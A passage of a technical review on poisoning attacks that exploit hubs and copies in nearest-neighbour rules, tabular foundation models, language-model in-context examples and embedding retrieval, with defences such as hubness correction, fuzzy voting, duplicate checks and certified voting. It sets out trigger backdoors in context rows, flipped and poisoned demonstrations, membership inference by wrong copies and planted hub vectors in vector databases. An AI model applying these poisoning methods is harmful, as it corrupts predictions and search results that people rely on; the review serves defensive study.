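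### Moving the query instead of the row

An attacker who can alter queries doesn't have to know them in advance. Nassiri and colleagues put a recognisable pattern, called a trigger, into a few context rows, labelled those rows benign, and then put the same trigger into malicious queries. The strongest version set a few features to 10 standard deviations above their means.

Ten trigger rows in a context of 2,000 were enough to make TabPFN-2.5 label 96 per cent of the triggered malicious queries in the CIC-IDS2017 network data as benign, and TabICL 99.7 per cent. On N-BaIoT, the figures were 100 and 99.7 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary queries stayed above 99.8 per cent on CIC-IDS2017 even when trigger rows made up a fifth of the context. By comparison, flipping 10 per cent of the labels in the same contexts barely lowered accuracy.

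Raw distances suggest why so few rows are enough. In standardised data, the average squared difference between two random rows is 2 in each feature. Between a triggered query and an ordinary row, it is about 101 in each trigger feature, while between a triggered query and a trigger row it is zero. The ten trigger rows would therefore tend to be the query's ten nearest neighbours, and would win any plain vote with k up to 19. They would be too far from ordinary queries to affect them. Like hubs, trigger rows are neighbours of many queries, but only of queries that the attacker has altered.

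XGBoost never mislabelled a triggered query, but as in the label-flipping test, Nassiri and colleagues had trained it on clean data.

They also tested an attacker who can only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows enter the context. This attacker filled up to 20 per cent of the context with the rows closest to the opposite class, taking equal numbers from both classes. Accuracy didn't fall systematically, even on the tenth of test rows closest to the other class. On CIC-IDS2017, for example, TabPFN-2.5's accuracy went from 99.8 to 99.6 per cent.

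This is weak evidence that choosing rows is harmless. Both tasks were almost perfectly solvable, the other 80 per cent of each context was a balanced random sample, and correctly labelled rows near a border can help a model locate it. An attacker targeting one query could instead leave out the nearby rows that support its true label, which Nassiri and colleagues did not test.

### One row that forces any answer

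In a simple enough model, a single row can produce any prediction the attacker wants. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, proved this for a transformer with one attention layer and no softmax, trained to predict numbers from examples of a linear relationship. With M context rows, its prediction is

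(1/M) × (the sum of y_i × x_i·Wq),

where W is a matrix learned in training. The attacker replaces one row and solves this equation for the new row's label. If R is the sum over the other rows and t is the prediction the attacker wants, the label has to be

y = (M × t − R)/(x·Wq).

For example, suppose there are 40 rows including the new one, the other 39 contribute R = 80, and x·Wq = 0.5 for the new row. To force a prediction of −3, the attacker sets the new row's label to (40 × (−3) − 80)/0.5 = −400. The attacker can instead keep an ordinary nonzero label and choose the features. The theorem holds throughout training for almost every randomly drawn query and, when the attacker chooses only the label, for almost every randomly drawn new row.

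Here the weights depend only on features, so the new row can succeed on its own. It succeeds because its label and features can be arbitrarily large. In two-class problems, however, the label has only two possible values and softmax weights can't exceed 1, so the theorem doesn't explain why one copy succeeds so often in TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5.

Anwar and colleagues also attacked larger models, transformers similar to GPT-2, with contexts of 40 rows and 20 features. Changing the features of one row brought the prediction close to the chosen value, but an attacker who could change only labels usually had to change several rows. Rows calculated from the formula above made these models less accurate but did not produce the chosen value. Longer contexts gave some protection when the attacker altered a fixed number of rows, but almost none when the attacker altered a fixed share of them.

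### Using wrong copies to find out who is in the data

An attacker can use wrong-label copies of a private record to find out whether that record is in the context. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *TabPATE*, added such copies one at a time and counted how many it took to change TabPFN's prediction. It took more copies if the record was already in the context with its correct label.

They compared each count with results from 128 simulated contexts, half of which contained the record. Across five datasets, this method had a ROC-AUC of 0.81 for telling members from non-members. It identified 29.7 per cent of members when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of non-members. The attacker needs to see only the predicted labels.

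An attacker who can also see the probabilities does better. Without poison, the model's confidence in the true label gave a ROC-AUC of 0.73. Adding 20 wrongly labelled copies raised this to 0.96, and the attack identified 75.4 per cent of members at the same threshold. The copies help because a member still has its own correctly labelled row at its exact position, while a non-member has only the wrong copies there. The gain varied between datasets. The ROC-AUC rose from 0.66 to almost 1 on German credit records, but only from 0.60 to 0.83 on blood-donation records.

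To protect the private rows, Wahdany and colleagues replace them with artificial ones. They divide the private rows among several copies of the model, which vote on the labels of the artificial rows, and add random noise to the votes. On the German credit data, this defence brought the performance of the confidence-based attack without poison close to guessing. Across five datasets, it also lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) from 76.7 per cent to 71.2 per cent under a loose privacy guarantee and to 55.6 per cent under a strict one.

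## Hubs in language-model prompts and retrieval systems

Language models can also predict labels from examples through in-context learning. A user puts a few labelled examples in the prompt, followed by an unlabelled text, and the model predicts the missing label with its parameters unchanged. If every prompt contains the same 16 examples, one of them can become a hub only if the model gives it more weight than the others. If software instead picks examples for each query by similarity, one example can appear in far more prompts than another.

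### When the model copies a wrong label

Early results suggested that wrong labels in a prompt hardly mattered. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, 16 randomly drawn training examples per prompt. Its average accuracy on six datasets of reviews and tweets was 67.9 per cent with correct labels and 67.4 per cent with random ones. This agreed with earlier work by Sewon Min and co-authors, who found that examples help mainly by showing what kind of text and which labels to expect.

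Random labels did much more harm when the examples were the training texts most similar to the query. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to a copying effect, in which the model is biased towards the labels of examples that closely resemble the query. They measured the effect on a set of product reviews by including an exact copy of the query among the examples. GPT-J predicted the copy's label 91 per cent of the time when that label was right and 74 per cent when it was wrong. For the larger GPT-NeoX, the figures were 94 and 82 per cent.

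GPT-J's usual accuracy on these reviews was about 84 per cent, so without the copy it would have chosen the wrong label about 16 per cent of the time. The mislabelled copy therefore changed at least about two-thirds of the predictions that would have been right. This effect is at least as strong as that of a single copy in Alparslan's tests of tabular foundation models, though those contexts were much larger.

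Attention is a possible mechanism. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work on attention heads that find preceding text similar to the current text and copy what followed it, much as the tabular models' attention votes favour similar rows.

### Random labels and flipped labels

Random labels are a weak attack on a two-class task, because half of them are right by chance and the examples are inconsistent. Flipping every label gives the model consistent evidence for the wrong rule. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels and found that, in many model families, accuracy fell in large models but not in small ones. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test with 16 examples per prompt and again found that flipped labels affected larger models more.

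This difference may arise partly because small models often have little accuracy to lose. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that flipped labels usually made predictions significantly worse when a model could beat random guessing with correct labels. Size is also not decisive on every task, since flipped labels lowered accuracy in models of all sizes on SUBJ, a dataset for telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

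Wrong labels in a prompt could lower accuracy because the model copies them or because it becomes confused and guesses. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) separated these explanations using tasks with more than two labels, in which every example of a class had the same wrong label. Models chose that wrong label more often as the number of examples grew, reaching twice the initial rate after 40 examples, which suggests copying. Predictions taken from an earlier layer were more accurate than those of the full model, so the later layers probably do much of the copying.

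More recent small models are also vulnerable. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no examples, with eight correctly labelled examples, and with eight examples with flipped labels.

| Task | No examples | Correct labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
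| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 60.9% | 77.6% | 58.9% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Average of eight datasets | 69.5% | 79.3% | 52.8% |

If the model had applied the flipped rule to the film reviews as well as it applied the correct one, its accuracy would have been about 7.5 per cent. Its actual accuracy was close to chance. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't learn reversed meanings for familiar label words. This inability gives little protection against an attacker who only wants wrong answers, because the flips still lowered accuracy by 45 points. On the duplicate-question task, by contrast, even mislabelled examples were far better than none, presumably because they showed the model what the task was.

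The damage grew with the number of flipped examples. On the two sentiment datasets, flipping one example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and flipping eight lowered it by more than 40.

Other work shows that the effect depends on the task and isn't limited to transformers. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped labels for financial news than to adopt a persona. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), state-space models, which don't use attention, also learned flipped labels on tasks that rely on information in the prompt, though models with attention gained most from extra examples. In 2026, researchers were still studying when demonstrated labels override the meaning of label words, as in *In-Context Fixation*.

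Krishna Kumar tested models far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The trend with size suggests that larger models would follow flipped labels more readily, but newer training may have made them better at recognising obviously wrong labels.

### Poisoned text with correct labels

An attacker can also do damage by altering the text of the examples without changing their labels. He, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, made up to five small edits per text, such as replacing words with synonyms, choosing those that most changed a model's internal representation of the example. Each prompt then contained five examples drawn at random from the poisoned set.

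When every example was poisoned, synonym edits reduced Llama2-7B's accuracy on the film reviews from 88.6 to 18.5 per cent. Guessing between the two labels would give about 50 per cent, so the model may often have produced something other than a valid label. Edits that He and colleagues had designed with Llama2-7B also reduced GPT-4's accuracy, from 95.1 to 81.5 per cent.

Poisoning 10 per cent of the examples lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy by more than 10 points, and poisoning 20 per cent lowered it by more than 19. If five examples are chosen at random for each prompt, about 41 per cent of prompts contain at least one poisoned example at the lower rate and 67 per cent at the higher. Prompts with any poisoned examples therefore lost roughly a quarter of their correct predictions, or slightly more.

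The study doesn't test hubs. He and colleagues drew the examples at random, so each one had the same chance of entering a prompt, and they didn't choose which ones to poison by how central they were.

They also tested random labels for comparison. They describe the loss for open models as less than 7 per cent, but it was that small in only 4 of the 15 results in their main table. The average loss was 14 points, and the largest was 31, on a task with four emotions, where only a quarter of random labels are right by chance. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost only about 3 points on average. This doesn't contradict the finding that larger models follow flipped labels more, because random labels don't teach a consistent wrong rule.

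### Example pools searched by similarity

A large collection of labelled examples won't fit into one prompt, so many systems search it anew for each query. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) writes the usual rule as

C_q = the K examples (x_i, y_i) with the highest scores s(q, x_i),

where s typically measures similarity in wording or meaning. This is the neighbour list of a k-nearest-neighbour rule, except that a language model then reads the list instead of counting votes. With 10,000 examples and K = 8, an average example appears in 8 of every 10,000 prompts. A hub with 20 times the average would appear in 160, and so would its wrong label.

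The order of the examples could add to the damage. Schoch and Ji's (2025) survey of the data used for in-context learning, *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, describes a common practice of putting the most similar example right before the query, and cites evidence that models favour labels close to the query. Some systems choose examples that differ from one another, but this doesn't limit how many prompts can include the same example.

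A search found no published counts of how often retrievers pick each example in a pool, so it isn't clear how strong the hubs in real pools are. Indirect evidence suggests hubs are likely. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) compared short passages by the Euclidean distance between their final internal representations in five language models. The k-occurrences were highly skewed, and the hubs were among the nearest neighbours of passages with unrelated meanings. But these passages were 20-word fragments cut at random from longer texts, and retrievers often use models trained specifically to compare texts, so the skew in a real pool could be quite different.

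A hub's wrong label may also have less effect than would be expected from the number of prompts it appears in. The copying effect is strongest when an example closely resembles the query, but a hub can be among the nearest examples only because the others are even farther away. It may then have little influence on the language model's prediction.

Retrieved examples also often have a different label from the query. In tests reported in *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), only 30.9 per cent of the examples chosen by similarity had the query's correct label. Flipping the label of one of the other examples takes no support away from the right answer and may add some, as with bad k-occurrences in a nearest-neighbour vote.

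The experiment suggested earlier for TabPFN-3 would measure the risk directly if it used the number of prompts each example enters instead of the example's attention weight.

### Natural and planted hubs in embedding search

Researchers have counted hubs in systems that search by embedding and return the matching items. These items have no class labels to flip, so the published attacks plant new content instead. An attacker might want an advertisement or misinformation to appear in the results of as many searches as possible.

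In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) studied systems that place images, text and sound in one embedding space. In their main test, they searched 5,000 images using 25,000 captions, five written for each image. If the top places were spread evenly, each image would rank first for five captions. The strongest natural hub ranked first for 102, at least 97 of which had been written for other images.

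One image planted by the attacker ranked first for 21,136 captions, or 85 per cent. By comparison, if the images had class labels and the system copied the label of the top match, flipping the label of the strongest natural hub could change at most 0.4 per cent of the answers.

The planted image mostly displaced the top result. The share of queries with a relevant image in first place fell from 48.4 to 10.9 per cent, but the share with one in the top ten fell only from 81.0 to 79.8 per cent, because a single item can take just one place in each list.

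The attack exploits a gap between images and text in the embedding space. The average cosine similarity between a caption and its correct image was 0.311, while the planted image had an average similarity of 0.392 to the captions. Image-to-image searches were harder to disrupt. With the same embedding model, a planted image ranked first for only 5.5 per cent of queries in a collection of bird pictures, although it reached the top ten for 87.7 per cent.

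These results are for an attacker who knows the embedding model. When Zhang and colleagues built the planted image with other models, it still ranked first for more than 76 per cent of captions in two of the four systems they tested, but for 0.2 per cent or less in the other two.

*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* describes a related attack on vector databases, which store embeddings and return the ones closest to a query. Many applications use these databases to find documents for a language model. The paper calls its method the Black-Hole Attack because the attacker plants vectors in central regions where hardly any real vectors lie. The scarcity of real vectors there also helps explain why natural hubs are much weaker than planted ones.

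The planted vectors made up 1 per cent of the database. With exact search, at least one appeared in the top ten results for 46 to 94 per cent of queries, depending on the text collection and embedding model. They filled 30 to 77 per cent of all top-ten places, compared with about 1 per cent under an even spread. The approximate search methods that large databases use were about as vulnerable as exact search.

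One per cent of a database of 500,000 vectors is 5,000 planted items, whereas Zhang and colleagues planted only one. The attacker also needs a way to store chosen vectors, for example by publishing a dataset with precomputed embeddings that others load without checking.

Neither attack shows what would happen if someone flipped the labels of existing hubs. Both are closer to adding poison rows, since the attacker controls both where an item lies and what it contains. A planted item with a wrong label in a pool of prompt examples could appear in many prompts, but its effect on predictions would depend on how the language model used it.

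### Hubs among predicted words

Hubs can also appear when a language model chooses its next token, a word or part of a word. The model takes the dot product of its representation of the preceding text with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, then turns these dot products into probabilities with a softmax. Nielsen and colleagues treated the ten most probable tokens for each text as its nearest neighbours and counted how often each token appeared among them.

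The counts were extremely uneven, with skewness above 40 for each of five models on each of three collections of 50,000 passages. Every model had at least one token that was among the ten most probable continuations for more than 10,000 passages.

These hubs were mostly common tokens such as "the", "and", commas and line breaks, and they varied with the type of text. For one model, Pythia, a hub's k-occurrence on a mixed collection had a rank correlation of 0.71 with its frequency in that collection, but 0.25 with its frequency in a collection of books. On the mixed collection, Pythia was correct 39 per cent of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28 per cent otherwise. The other models were also more accurate when they predicted hubs.

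Nielsen and colleagues proved that distance concentration, which helps produce hubs in ordinary high-dimensional data, doesn't explain the hubs in language-model predictions. They define the distance between a text x and a token y as 1 − p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x. The probabilities of the v tokens in the vocabulary add up to 1, so the average distance is always 1 − 1/v, whatever the number of dimensions. The variance of the distance is the average squared difference between p and 1/v. Distances concentrate only if this variance approaches zero relative to the squared average. That would require the model to assign almost the same probability to every token, which a useful language model doesn't do.

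The theorem rules out one cause of hubs but does not identify the actual one. Pythia's predictions had hubs from the start of training, when k-occurrence was only weakly related to word frequency. This relation grew stronger during training, so the model may have started with a tendency towards hubs and learned to use it for common words.

Hub flipping in a nearest-neighbour rule has no direct counterpart in next-token prediction, because a popular token is a possible answer rather than a stored example whose label can be wrong. Nielsen and colleagues see no need to remove hubs there. They recommend hubness reduction, where relevant, for people who compare a model's internal representations by Euclidean or cosine distance, as may happen in a search through an example pool.

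## Defences and what they cost

A defence can change how a predictor measures distance, how the neighbours vote, which labels it accepts or who can edit the context. Several defences that work against flipped hub labels do little against an attacker who copies one query into the context, and vice versa.

### Correcting the distances

A point near the centre of the data is closer than other points to queries on average. One remedy subtracts this advantage. If c is the mean of the data, the corrected distance between a query q and a stored point x is

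D(q, x) = |q − x|² − |q − c|² − |x − c|².

Expanding the squares gives −2(q − c)·(x − c). The correction therefore centres the data by moving the origin to the mean, then ranks points by their dot product with the query. The average of D(q, x) over all points q is zero for every x, so no point is closer to the queries on average than any other.

The cross-polytope from earlier, with one central point and 20 vertices, shows the effect. The centre is at distance 1 from every vertex, so its corrected distance from each is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0. Two vertices at distance √2 also have a corrected distance of 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the centre is now tied with 18 other vertices as each vertex's nearest neighbour. If the software breaks ties at random, the centre is the nearest neighbour of about one vertex instead of all 20, and flipping its label at k = 1 changes about one prediction.

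Centring can overcorrect. In the earlier example of seven points on a line, the dot products were almost exactly centred, and the two outermost points received most of the attention. Another problem is that the overall mean of clustered data may be far from every cluster, so the DisSimLocal method of Hara and colleagues replaces c with the mean of each point's nearest neighbours. Feldbauer and colleagues include it in *scikit-hubness*, along with local scaling and mutual proximity, which did well in an earlier survey.

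Local scaling takes account of how crowded each point's surroundings are. It ranks stored points by

|q − x|² / (σ_q × σ_x),

where σ is a point's distance to its own k-th nearest neighbour. A hub in a crowded spot has a small σ, which increases its scaled distance. The increase isn't always large enough. On the cross-polytope with k = 3, σ is 1 for the centre and √2 for each vertex. The scaled value is 0.71 between a vertex and the centre and at least 1 between two vertices, so the centre stays in every list. Local scaling also favours isolated points. If one row's σ is four times another's, it ranks as if it were at half its actual distance, which could help an attacker who adds an outlying row.

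Mutual proximity scores a query q and a point x by how unusual the distance between them is for both. If the two sides are treated as independent, the score is the share of points farther from q than x is, multiplied by the share of points farther from x than q is. Suppose a 100-dimensional Gaussian dataset has a point exactly at the mean. It is about 10 units from a typical query, closer than almost all other points, so the first share is about 1. But it is also about 10 units from every other point, so the second share is one half and the score is 0.5. For an ordinary point 12 units from the query, both shares are about 0.993 and the score is 0.99. The central point now ranks behind more than a quarter of the others.

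None of these corrections uses labels, so wrong labels don't affect them. But even a perfect correction only makes flipping hubs' labels no more harmful than flipping labels at random. In the earlier example where a tenth of the points filled half of the neighbour lists, equal k-occurrences would cut the share of predictions spoiled by targeting hubs from about 13.5 to 0.9 per cent. Real corrections are partial, and the normalisation of Fei and colleagues, for instance, removed only about a quarter of the skewness in image embeddings. Vartanian and colleagues tested dimension reduction against added rows, and it also gave only partial protection.

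The exact methods compare every pair of points, about 5 billion pairs for 100,000 rows. Feldbauer and colleagues' package also has approximate versions that need computation proportional to the number of rows.

### Finding hubs, and reasons to keep them

Counting k-occurrences exactly also requires comparing all pairs. Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *On Finding Hubs in High Dimensions with Sampling*, describe a cheaper algorithm called SamHub:

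1. Draw s points at random and find the k nearest neighbours of each in the whole dataset.
2. Keep the s points that appear most often in these lists as candidates.
3. Find the k nearest candidates to every point in the dataset, and rank the candidates by how often they appear.

Each search takes about s × n distance calculations instead of n². A small sample is enough to pick out strong hubs as candidates. By their theorem for k = 1, sampling about 500 of 10,000 points is nearly certain to pick out a hub that is the nearest neighbour of 4 per cent of the data, provided that ordinary points are each the nearest neighbour of about one other point.

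The next table shows how many of the ten strongest hubs SamHub found with k = 10. Dong and colleagues chose the smallest sample that made SamHub roughly as accurate as competing approximate methods.

| Dataset | Similarity | Skewness | Exact search | SamHub | Top ten found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gisette | Euclidean distance | 4.7 | 3.6 s | 0.85 s | 70% |
| Mutants | Dot product | 30.3 | 114.8 s | 2.3 s | 90% |
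| ADL1 | Dot product | 70.9 | 34.8 s | 0.25 s | 100% |

Weaker hubs are harder to find. On a set of time series with a skewness of 2.5, sampling 20 per cent of the points found only 70 per cent of the top ten hubs. Skewness also depends on the similarity measure. For the Gisette data set, it was 4.7 with Euclidean distance but 19.7 with dot products. A defender therefore has to search with the same measure as the predictor. An attacker with a copy of the data can use the same algorithm to choose targets.

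Hubs may be worth keeping once they are found. Large vector databases often search a graph that links each vector to nearby ones. The popular HNSW method adds coarser layers on top for long jumps. *Down with the Hierarchy* compared it with a single-layer graph on 13 datasets of 1 million to 100 million vectors and found practically the same speed and accuracy without the extra layers. On two of the datasets, the single-layer software also used 38 to 39 per cent less peak memory while building the graph.

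The paper's explanation is that hubs already provide the long-distance connections. With Euclidean distance, searches visited a small set of nodes far more often than the rest, and this imbalance grew with dimension. If the explanation is right, deleting hub rows could make searches slower or less accurate. A system could avoid this by leaving hubs in the search graph and changing only how they vote.

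### Replacing a hub's label with its record

Hubness-weighted voting reduces the votes of points that often appear in the neighbour lists of points with a different label. If B is a point's number of bad occurrences, its vote has the weight

exp(−(B − the mean of B) / the standard deviation of B).

A point three standard deviations above the mean gets about a twentieth of the weight of a point at the mean. The weighting helps only if the query's neighbour list also contains better neighbours. On the dataset with five empty images as hubs, it raised accuracy only from 21.2 to 27.1 per cent. When those hubs fill a query's whole neighbour list, reducing all five weights by a similar factor leaves the result unchanged.

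Other methods replace a neighbour's label with its record, the classes of the points that have had it as a neighbour. Tomašev, Mladenić and colleagues (2020), in *Hubness-based fuzzy measures for high-dimensional k-nearest neighbor classification*, describe a fuzzy version, in which each neighbour divides its vote among the classes. The share that x gives to class c is

(N_c(x) + λ) / (N(x) + Cλ),

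where N_c(x) is the number of points of class c that have x among their k nearest neighbours, N(x) is the total over all classes, C is the number of classes and λ is a small constant. Suppose 46 of the 50 points that have a hub as a neighbour belong to class A and 4 to class B. With λ = 1, the hub gives 47/52, or 90 per cent, of its vote to A even if an attacker has changed its own label to B.

In the plain vote, a hub's flipped label affects every list that contains the hub. In the fuzzy vote, it affects the records of the hub's own k neighbours. Since every point has exactly k neighbours, a hub's label affects no more records than any other label. The fuzzy vote was right 59.5 per cent of the time on the empty-image data.

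For each class, a Bayesian version multiplies the probabilities of seeing each neighbour given that class. It treats the neighbours as independent, although nearby points often appear together. A third version, called hubness information, combines each neighbour's record with its label, and gives the label more weight when the neighbour appears rarely.

Tomašev and Buza compared these methods with the plain vote and with an adaptive distance rule, which divides the distance to a stored point by that point's distance to the nearest point of another class. The table gives average error rates with k = 5 and a noise rate of 30 per cent, for both the uniform and the hubness-proportional noise described earlier.

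| Rule | Images, original labels | Images, uniform noise | Images, hub noise | Gaussian classes, hub noise | UCI tables, hub noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 20.2% | 29.5% | 56.2% | 66.2% | 34.7% |
| Hubness-weighted | 18.8% | 26.8% | 38.2% | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Hubness information | 18.4% | 23.2% | 31.0% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| Adaptive distance | 19.0% | 25.0% | 27.2% | 29.9% | 27.1% |
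| Bayesian | 20.0% | 23.0% | 24.6% | 25.9% | 23.9% |
| Fuzzy | 18.6% | 20.4% | 20.8% | 25.3% | 20.2% |

On the images, hub noise added 36 percentage points to the plain vote's error and 2.2 to the fuzzy vote's. The fuzzy vote's average error was about the same under both types of noise, as expected from its construction. On gisette, where hub noise reduced the plain vote's accuracy to about chance, the fuzzy vote was still right 90.9 per cent of the time.

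On clean data, the defences usually lost little or no accuracy compared with the plain vote. On the vehicle data, the fuzzy vote's accuracy was 63.4 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent for the plain vote. The Bayesian version fell further behind on the ozone data, where uniform noise reduced its accuracy from 88.7 to 66.5 per cent and the plain vote's from 93.3 to 77.1. As the neighbourhood size k increased, the fuzzy vote stopped improving somewhere between k = 5 and k = 10, and the version that mixes records with labels overtook it at large k.

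### When poisoned labels shape the weights

All the voting methods in the table except the plain vote learn their weights or records from labels that may be wrong. The adaptive distance rule fails completely on the cross-polytope. After an attacker flips the centre's label, the centre and every vertex are each at distance 1 from their closest point with a different label. The rule divides every distance by 1, so the centre still gives its wrong label to all 20 vertices at k = 1.

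An attacker can also use hubness weighting to reduce the influence of a correctly labelled hub, by flipping the labels of points that have it as a neighbour. If the average bad count is 2 with a standard deviation of 5, a hub with no bad occurrences has a weight of about 1.5. Flipping the labels of 12 of those points lowers the weight to about 0.14, ignoring the small change in the average and standard deviation.

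Tomašev and Buza did not test the worst case for the plain vote, in which the attacker flips the labels of all the strongest hubs. A calculation suggests that the fuzzy vote would still work well in this case. Take 1,000 points in two classes with k = 5, where 100 hubs fill half of the 5,000 places in neighbour lists. Flipping the hubs' labels makes half the votes wrong under the plain vote. Under the fuzzy vote, the hubs contribute five wrong entries each, or 500 in total. Even if these all fall on hubs, they make up only 20 per cent of the hubs' 2,500 entries.

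An attacker who knows about the fuzzy vote would choose other targets. To make half of the hubs' entries wrong, the attacker has to change 1,250 of them. Each flipped label makes at most five wrong, so the attack takes at least 250 flips instead of 100. The best targets are points whose neighbours are all hubs. These points don't have to be hubs themselves, so a defender who inspects only hub labels could miss them.

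### Checking labels by their neighbours

A label check can correct labels in the context before any vote. The simplest rule relabels each row with the majority label of its nearest neighbours, sometimes only if the majority is large enough. The label sanitization study mentioned earlier proposes such a rule to defend linear classifiers.

This repair can spread a flipped hub's wrong label to other points. Suppose an attacker flips the label of the centre of the cross-polytope, so that only one of the 21 labels is wrong. If the software then relabels all rows at once with k = 1, the centre gets its original label back from a vertex, but all 20 vertices take the wrong label from the centre, raising the number of wrong labels from 1 to 20. With k = 3, the repair works because two of each vertex's three nearest neighbours have correct labels.

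Checking hubs first also solves this problem, because the software corrects the centre's wrong label before the vertices can copy it. This order doesn't help when several flipped hubs are neighbours of one another. The five empty images, for example, had identical features, so the four nearest neighbours of each were the other four. If an attacker had given all five the same wrong label, a four-neighbour check would have confirmed it for each image.

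A hub's label can be checked against the labels of all the points that have it as a neighbour, which provide more evidence than its own few nearest neighbours. If 30 per cent of labels are wrong at random, the standard error of a class share is about 20 percentage points when estimated from five neighbours, and about 6.5 points when estimated from 50 points that have the hub as a neighbour. A flipped label is therefore easier to detect on a hub than on an ordinary point, provided the labels around the hub are mostly right.

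Both checks depend on how the errors are spread. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) argues that a nearest-neighbour rule's resistance to noise depends on how concentrated the noise is. If 20 per cent of two-class labels are wrong at random, a five-neighbour majority is wrong about 5.8 per cent of the time. If the same number of errors falls in a region holding one fifth of the data, so that every label there is wrong, the majority is wrong almost everywhere in that region and relabelling can't recover the correct labels.

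People can check labels against other evidence, such as the original document or a second expert's opinion. Their time is limited, so it helps to check the hubs first. In the example where a tenth of the rows fill half of the places in the neighbour lists, checking that tenth secures half of the votes, while checking the same number of random rows would secure only about a tenth. This advantage disappears in data without hubs, and the rows with a high k-occurrence in the original table may not be the ones that most affect a neural network's predictions.

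### Looking for copies of the query

Hub inspection is unlikely to find a mislabelled copy of a single query, because the copy may affect no other prediction. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* tested a check that compares the query with every context row before each prediction and raises an alarm if any row has exactly the same features. The check needs no model or threshold, and it found every copy in the experiments, whether the attacker had inserted one or five.

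Without an attack, the defence raised a false alarm for 2.1 per cent of queries, averaged over the 30 datasets. The rate was zero or nearly zero on most of them, but 9.1 per cent on spambase, 18.7 per cent on wine and 29.3 per cent on mammography, where genuine rows often have identical features.

At a false-alarm rate of 2.1 per cent, a system that answers 10,000 queries a day would raise about 210 false alarms a day. If ten of those queries were attacks, fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real. Limiting alarms to queries whose duplicates have conflicting labels would eliminate false alarms on 29 of the 30 datasets. But it would miss nearly all the attacks, because only 17 of the 1,480 targets had a genuine duplicate with the correct label.

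One way to handle alarms with less work is to repeat the prediction without the duplicate rows and send the case to a person only if the label changes. This requires a second pass through the model, and it would sometimes remove useful evidence, since a genuine duplicate may be the best guide to the right answer.

The attacker can evade the check by changing one feature slightly. Allowing for small differences would catch some near-copies but raise more false alarms. Alparslan also points out that a row could be close to the query only in the model's internal representation, so comparing features wouldn't find it. Designing such a row would require knowledge of the model, unlike copying the query.

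### Predictions that a few edits cannot change

Some predictions cannot be changed by flipping r labels, whichever labels the attacker chooses. As shown earlier, each flip lowers the margin of a plain two-class vote by at most 2. If the margin is M votes, r flips leave at least M − 2r, so the prediction cannot change when 2r is less than M.

An 18–3 vote among 21 neighbours keeps the same winner after any seven label flips. If the votes have unequal but fixed weights, the prediction is safe against r flips when twice the total weight of the r heaviest rows with the winning label is less than the margin.

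The plain vote's guarantee also covers added rows. Each new row can replace at most one neighbour, which again lowers the margin by at most 2. Jinyuan Jia and co-authors published certificates of this kind for nearest-neighbour rules in 2022, covering rows that an attacker adds, removes or modifies.

These guarantees suit small attacks. Withstanding 150 flips in a context of 1,000 rows would require a margin of more than 300 votes, and a neighbourhood large enough to provide that margin may cover several classes. The guarantees also hold even if the attacker chooses a different set of flips for each query. In hub flipping, the same flips have to affect many queries, so more predictions may remain unchanged than the certificates guarantee.

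The argument extends to other models if they are trained on disjoint subsets of the data and then vote. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published in 2021, uses a fixed rule to divide the training data, trains a model on each subset, and takes the majority vote. A flipped label or an added row affects only one subset, so it can change only one vote. As before, r such changes cannot alter a two-class prediction if 2r is less than the margin.

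For example, a context of 2,400 rows could be split into 25 contexts of about 96 rows each. A 22–3 vote has a margin of 19, so flipping or adding any nine rows cannot change the result. If the rule assigns rows by their features alone, all exact copies of a query go to the same subset and can affect only one vote. Slightly different copies may go to different subsets. The main drawback is that each model has only 96 rows to learn from, which will lower accuracy on difficult tables. The method also gives no guarantee against hundreds of flips spread over all 25 subsets.

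### Reweighting the context of a tabular model

The margin guarantee for a plain vote doesn't apply to TabPFN-3 or TabPFN-3.5. Both end in a vote, but the weights in that vote depend on the context labels. Biloš and colleagues suggest hub-aware reweighting of the context as future work. This would give less influence to rows that affect many predictions, much as hubness-weighted voting does.

Reweighting could fail if it is applied only in the final vote. In the TabPFN-3.5 predictions that one wrong copy changed, setting the copy's weight to zero in the final vote would still leave the wrong label with about 66 per cent of the remaining votes, because the copy has already changed the weights of the other rows. A flipped hub could have a similar effect. Removing a suspicious row before the model processes the context would avoid the problem, but the model would have to be run again.

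### Controlling who can edit the context

Alparslan argues that write access to the context amounts to access to the predictions. He recommends giving people only the access they need, often read-only, and applying the same limits to the software that selects context rows. To guard against label flips, an organisation could also require a second person to approve changes to the labels of strong hubs.

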